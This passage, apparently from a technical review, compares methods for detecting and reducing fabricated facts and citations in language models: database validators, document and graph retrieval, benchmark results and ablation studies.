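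*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) describes a similar search by title for the references in 17,842 papers from computational linguistics conferences. People then looked up every unmatched reference. About one in 39 of the 2025 papers contained invented references. Researchers in that field may use language models more than doctors do, so this comparison is weaker.

### When a missing record shows that a claim is false

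If a claim has no record in a database, it may be false, or the database may be incomplete. Suppose a model makes 100 claims about which genes cause which diseases, and 90 of them are true. A database with 80% of the true facts and no false ones would confirm 72 claims. The other 28 would be 18 true claims and 10 false ones, so most claims without a record would be true. If the database contained 99% of the true facts, about 11 claims would have no record, and 10 of those would be false.

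A missing record is good evidence of an error only if the database is nearly complete for its subject. Package registries are close to complete because a package has to be in the registry before the standard command can install it. Catalogues of disease genes are not, because geneticists keep making discoveries and curators need time to add them. Bibliographic databases are in between. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), a model with web search rechecked 75 references that a database lookup had classed as invented, and eight turned out to be real.

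Even a complete registry gives wrong results if the program looks up the wrong names. Some Python modules come with the language, and counting these as invented would have raised the small models' rate from 24.7% to 32.3%. Other packages are installed under one name and loaded under another, such as PyYAML, which programmers load as "yaml". Churilov's earlier results included many such names and relied on an old list that lacked newer packages. Correcting these and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

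İlter had to make a much bigger correction. The first version of the study, from January 2026, reported that 17.0% of the citations led nowhere. The corrected rate of fabrication is 0.14%. The original program read the references from PDF files and often joined an identifier to the text after it, so the lookup failed. None of the 939 citations it classed as "phantoms" was fabricated. It also extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers, including three that contained nine of the 13 fabrications.

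İlter concludes that validators should report "not found" separately from "not checked". Otherwise, a temporary server outage could make an honest author look like a cheat.

A record that differs from a claim does not always refute it either. If a catalogue lists BRCA1 as a cause of inherited breast cancer, an answer that gives BRCA2 is also correct, because variants in either gene can cause the disease. The program can treat a different value as a contradiction only when there is one correct value, as with a person's date of birth.

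### When the record exists but the answer is still wrong

Database records can be wrong. One reference in İlter's collection attributed an article in *Nature* to "Jo, A.", although two journalists wrote it. The name resembles the illustrator's, Paweł Jońca, so the authors had probably copied a faulty record. A validator that used the same record would have confirmed the mistake.

Records also go out of date. A court decision stays in the database after a higher court overturns it, so a lookup will find it. Lawyers use a separate tool called a *citator* to check whether a case is still good law. Commercial citators require a subscription, and the Free Law Project is building a free one.

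A more common problem may be that the source is real and current but does not support the claim. HalluHard found many of these content failures even after web search had removed most reference failures. Databases of cases and papers can usually show that a source exists, but checking what it supports requires a person or model to read the full text. Hicks points out that the Free Law Project's lookup shows the user where to read a case but does not test whether it supports the point. If models continue to invent fewer references, lookups will catch a shrinking share of their errors.

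Many claims have no record to check them against. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Every case cited in such a brief could be real, current and correctly described, so only a lawyer who knows the client and the dispute is likely to notice what is wrong.

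## How do the methods compare, and does combining them help?

Most experiments described so far tested one method on questions chosen to suit it. A fair comparison requires testing several methods on the same questions and counting wrong answers separately from abstentions.

### Web pages and a knowledge graph

*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,409 questions about finance, sports, music, films and general subjects. Each question comes with up to 50 web pages from a search engine and access to a knowledge graph of 2.6 million entities. In the automatic grading, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0. The table shows how GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, did on 1,335 of these questions.

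| Sources | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 33.5% | 13.5% | 53.0% | 20.0 |
| 5 web pages | 35.9% | 28.2% | 35.9% | 7.7 |
| 5 web pages and the graph | 41.3% | 25.1% | 33.6% | 16.2 |
| 50 web pages and the graph | 43.6% | 30.1% | 26.3% | 13.4 |

Adding the five web pages produced about two more right answers and 15 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Adding the graph as well produced five more right answers and three fewer wrong ones, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its brief, precise facts. GPT-4 Turbo still scored best with no sources, because it then declined to answer more than half of the questions. Llama 3 70B declined fewer questions without sources, and its score rose with each added source, from 3.4 to 9.1.

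These were simple systems that filled a fixed space in the model's input with text from the pages. The test also favours the graph somewhat, since 45% of the questions came from templates that the researchers filled with entities from knowledge graphs. The 50 pages contained the answers to an estimated 74% of these questions and 93% of the others.

Yang and colleagues also tested five commercial products, including Copilot Pro and Perplexity. People graded the answers and found 16–25% of them wrong.

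Later systems did much better. *CacheRAG* (Sun and Chen, 2026) describes one that looks up similar past questions and uses their successful queries as examples. If the first query finds too little, the system follows more links in the graph, up to three steps deep, or collects everything directly connected to an entity. Sun and Chen had also worked on CRAG.

| System | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
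| DeepSeek V3 from memory | 40.0% | 14.0% | 46.0% |
| apex, from CRAG's 2024 competition | 69.2% | 15.6% | 15.2% |
| CacheRAG without the deeper search | 58.3% | 9.2% | 32.5% |
| CacheRAG without past queries | 78.1% | 12.5% | 9.4% |
| CacheRAG | 82.4% | 11.2% | 6.4% |

The deeper search mostly turned abstentions into right answers, but it also added two wrong answers per 100 questions. It mattered far more than the choice of language model, since CacheRAG answered 79% to 83% of questions correctly with each of four models. CacheRAG took 9.4 seconds per question, compared with 6.0 for apex.

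Scores from different papers are harder to compare. *KERAG* (2025), for example, reports that apex got only 65.2% right and 19.4% wrong.

### Documents or graphs?

CRAG supplied a ready-made graph, but many organisations have only documents and must decide whether to build a graph from them. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) compared the options using the same documents, retrieval limits and model, Llama 3.1 8B. The first two columns give F1 scores, and the last two give the share of questions answered correctly.

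| Method | Single facts | Two-step questions | Questions across several documents | Those with no answer in the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document retrieval | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0% | 96.0% |
| Triples alone | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2% | 98.7% |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG, local search | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0% | 80.1% |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG, community summaries | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4% | 19.3% |
| HippoRAG2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3% | 85.7% |

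HippoRAG2 uses a graph of entities to find passages, then gives the model the original text. It did best on questions that combine facts, though only by about three points, while plain document retrieval did best on questions about single facts. Triples alone did badly, partly because a language model had extracted them and only about two thirds of the answers appeared in the graph.

The last column matters most for confabulation because it covers questions the documents can't answer, where the right reply is to say so. With community summaries, the model gave that reply only 19% of the time, probably because a summary of a broad theme looks relevant to almost any question about it. When GPT-4o replaced GPT-4o-mini for building the graph in a test of local search, overall accuracy rose from 71% to 75%, but accuracy on the unanswerable questions fell from 89% to 81%.

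*When to use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with novels, but a weaker one with medical guidelines. The table gives accuracy with document retrieval first, then with HippoRAG2.

| Task | Novels | Medical guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fact | 60.9% → 60.1% | 64.7% → 66.3% |
| Connect several facts | 42.9% → 53.4% | 58.6% → 62.0% |
| Summarise | 51.3% → 64.1% | 65.8% → 63.1% |

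One possible reason is that guidelines already put related facts close together, while a novel scatters them over many chapters.

The evidence on summaries is mixed. Han and colleagues compared generated summaries with human-written ones about particular roles or events, and found that document retrieval did about as well as the best graph methods. When they asked GPT-4o to choose the better of two summaries, its choice often changed with their order. But it consistently rated document retrieval better for covering the details of a question and community summaries better for variety.

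Graphs also require more computation. For one collection, Han and colleagues needed 135 seconds to prepare the documents for ordinary retrieval, 5,560 seconds to build Microsoft's kind of graph and 7,702 seconds to build a graph of triples. Searching was then faster with Microsoft's graph (1,249 seconds) than with ordinary retrieval (1,724 seconds), but much slower with triples (14,434 seconds). On a test with long documents, HippoRAG2 used 221 million tokens, compared with 33 million for ordinary retrieval. Most of HippoRAG2's tokens went into building the graph, so the average number per question falls if people ask many questions about documents that rarely change.

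Search agents, which can use one result to write the next query, did not reliably close the gap between document retrieval and graph-based retrieval in *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026). On three sets of multi-step questions, the best graph method beat document retrieval by an average of 27 points with a single search. The lead was 22 points with one search agent, 32 with another and 26 with agents trained by reinforcement learning.

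The gap may overstate the advantage of graph methods, however. The document searches covered all of Wikipedia as of 2018. Building a graph of that with a language model would be very expensive, so the graphs may have covered fewer documents, which would have made the right ones easier to find. When Han and colleagues used the same documents for every method, the best graph method led by only three points on HotpotQA, one of the same question sets. Both groups also used fairly small models, and the lead shrank when Fan, Xue and colleagues used larger ones.

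Document and graph retrieval each answer some questions that the other misses. Han and colleagues found that 11.6% of the questions that span several documents were answered correctly only with document retrieval, and 13.6% only with GraphRAG's local search. Giving Llama 3.1 70B the results of both searches raised accuracy by 6.4% over the best single method. Having a model choose one method for each question raised it by just 1.1%, but required one search per question instead of two.

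### Memory, search and supplied documents

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives fuller results from Google's FACTS tests of memory, search and grounding, including how often models declined to answer. The share of wrong answers in the table is 100% minus the shares of right answers and abstentions.

| Model | Memory: right | Memory: wrong | Search: right | Search: wrong | Supplied document: accurate |
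|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | ~22% | 84% | ~12% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | ~31% | 78% | ~13% | 70% |
| o3 | 57% | ~41% | 75% | ~18% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31% | ~56% | 73% | ~10% | 62% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16% | ~16% | 68% | ~10% | 58% |

A model's score on one test is a poor predictor of its score on another. GPT-5 and o3 recalled about the same number of facts, but GPT-5's long answers based on a document were almost twice as accurate as o3's. GPT-5 mini recalled very few facts and declined to answer two thirds of the memory questions, yet with search it scored within about five points of Claude Opus 4.5. A small model with search may therefore be a reasonable choice for looking up facts.

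The memory and search columns are not directly comparable because the tests select questions differently. The memory test includes only questions that five open models all got wrong, while the search test excludes questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

Scores have since risen a little. In March 2026, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest, Gemini 3.1 Pro led on memory with 79% and on search with 86%, and GPT-5.2 led on supplied documents with 76%. Even with the right document in its input, the best model still gave about one inaccurate answer in four.

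### Removing one part at a time

To find out what each part of a combined system contributes, researchers remove it and repeat the test. This is called an *ablation*. One example comes from a competition based on CRAG-MM, a successor to CRAG with questions about images. *Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG* (2025) reports these results:

| System | Right | Wrong | Declined |
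|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 25.0% | 59.6% | 15.4% |
| With retrieval | 27.9% | 62.5% | 9.6% |
| With retrieval and verification | 14.4% | 2.9% | 82.7% |

Retrieval alone increased both right and wrong answers. The full system, which checks answers before giving them, removed nearly all the wrong answers but also about half of the right ones. All the percentages are multiples of 1/104, so the test may have had only 104 questions, with 15 right answers and three wrong ones in the last row. *CRAG-MM* (2025) reports a similar pattern among the competition's winners, whose models had the lowest rates of wrong answers mainly because they declined to answer more often, which also lowered their accuracy.

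An ontology seems to help more when a program enforces it than when the model only reads it. *OGDA* (2026) tests an agent that analyses collections of data files. An ordinary agent scored 56.4%, and letting it read an ontology of the data raised this to 60.9%. The full system, in which the ontology also controls what data the agent can use, scored 73.0%. Without the verifier that checks the ontology as it is built, the full system's score fell to 66.6%.

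*LLM based Knowledge Graph Approach to Automating Medical Device Regulatory Compliance* (2026) reports ablations of a system that classifies medical devices under official rules. Accuracy was 79.5% without the knowledge graph and 83.2% without the validation layer. The full system scored higher than either, so both parts helped, the graph more than the validation layer.

*AtomicRAG* (2026) describes a system that splits documents into single facts and links them in a graph. The system averaged 68.1 across general questions, medical texts and novels. Removing both the graph search and the step that breaks up questions lowered the score by 3.0 points. Replacing the single facts with ordinary passages, with the other parts in place, lowered it by 8.4. Some of the benefit that people credit to graphs may therefore come from storing facts in smaller pieces.

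Adding a component can also make results worse. *ArticleMiner* (2026) tests a system that extracts data from scientific papers. With Claude Haiku 4.5, removing the ontology lowered F1 by 2 to 16 points, depending on the type of data. But removing the "paper intelligence" component raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on one set of tables from 32.1 to 44.6, while lowering Haiku's from 25.9 to 23.4. Developers who switch models should therefore repeat their ablations.

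### What a validator adds to retrieval

None of these experiments takes a single system and removes document retrieval, a graph, an ontology check and a database validator one at a time. But a calculation with invented numbers can show how two of these methods could work together.

Suppose a system with retrieval receives 1,000 questions, answers 800 correctly and 150 incorrectly, and declines 50. A validator can then check 60% of the answers against a database. Of the answers it checks, it flags and withholds 90% of the wrong ones and 3% of the right ones.

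- Wrong answers withheld: 150 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 81, which leaves 69.
- Right answers withheld: 800 × 0.6 × 0.03 ≈ 14, which leaves about 786.
- Questions without an answer: 50 + 81 + 14 = 145.

Wrong answers fall from 150 of the 950 given (15.8%) to 69 of 855 (8.1%). The validator could not check 60 of these 69 answers. Even perfect detection would leave those 60 errors, so higher coverage would help more than better detection.

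This calculation assumes that the validator detects the retriever's errors as well as it detects others. This assumption fails if both use the same faulty source. If a database names the wrong gene for a disease, the retriever passes the error to the model, and the validator finds a record that agrees with the answer. The table shows what happens if some of the 90 wrong answers that the validator covers come from errors in a shared source.

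| Wrong answers from shared faults | Right | Wrong | Withheld or declined | Errors among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 786 | 69 | 145 | 8.1% |
| 30 | 786 | 96 | 118 | 10.9% |
| 60 | 786 | 123 | 91 | 13.5% |
| 90 | 786 | 150 | 64 | 16.0% |

In the last row, the validator catches no errors but withholds 14 correct answers, so the answers that pass are slightly less reliable than they would be with no validator. Users may also trust them more because they have passed a check.

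Two databases may not be independent, since one may have copied its records from the other. A validator therefore helps most when its records come from different curators or from the original publications.

### Which method suits which question?

The table matches kinds of question to the methods that the evidence favours. Most rows depend on a single test, often of older models.

| Kind of question | Method | Evidence |
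|---|---|---|
| A fact about a well-known subject | The model's memory | Mallen and colleagues got better results by searching only for obscure subjects than by searching every time |
| A single fact stated in a document | Document retrieval | It scored highest on single facts in Han and colleagues' comparison |
| An answer that combines several documents | A graph that leads to the original passages | HippoRAG2 scored 70%, against 67% for document retrieval, in the same comparison |
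| A varied overview of a whole collection | Community summaries of a graph | GPT-4o preferred them for variety, but not for detail, in the same comparison |
| A question that the documents may not answer | Document retrieval, with the option to decline | The model recognised 96% of such questions, against 19% with community summaries, in the same comparison |
| A figure from a company's database | A query that a program builds from described concepts and relations | Ai's system answered 37 of 38 questions correctly, against 21 when the model wrote the SQL |
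| The official code for a biomedical term | Lookup in an ontology | Caufield and colleagues got 98 of 100 Gene Ontology codes right with lookup and three without it, using GPT-3.5 |
| Whether a cited paper exists | Database lookup, then a human check | Reviewers confirmed 91% of a sample of the references that Topaz and colleagues' audit had flagged |
| What a cited case or paper supports | Search, then a person who reads the source | In HalluHard, about a third of cited legal claims failed even with web search |
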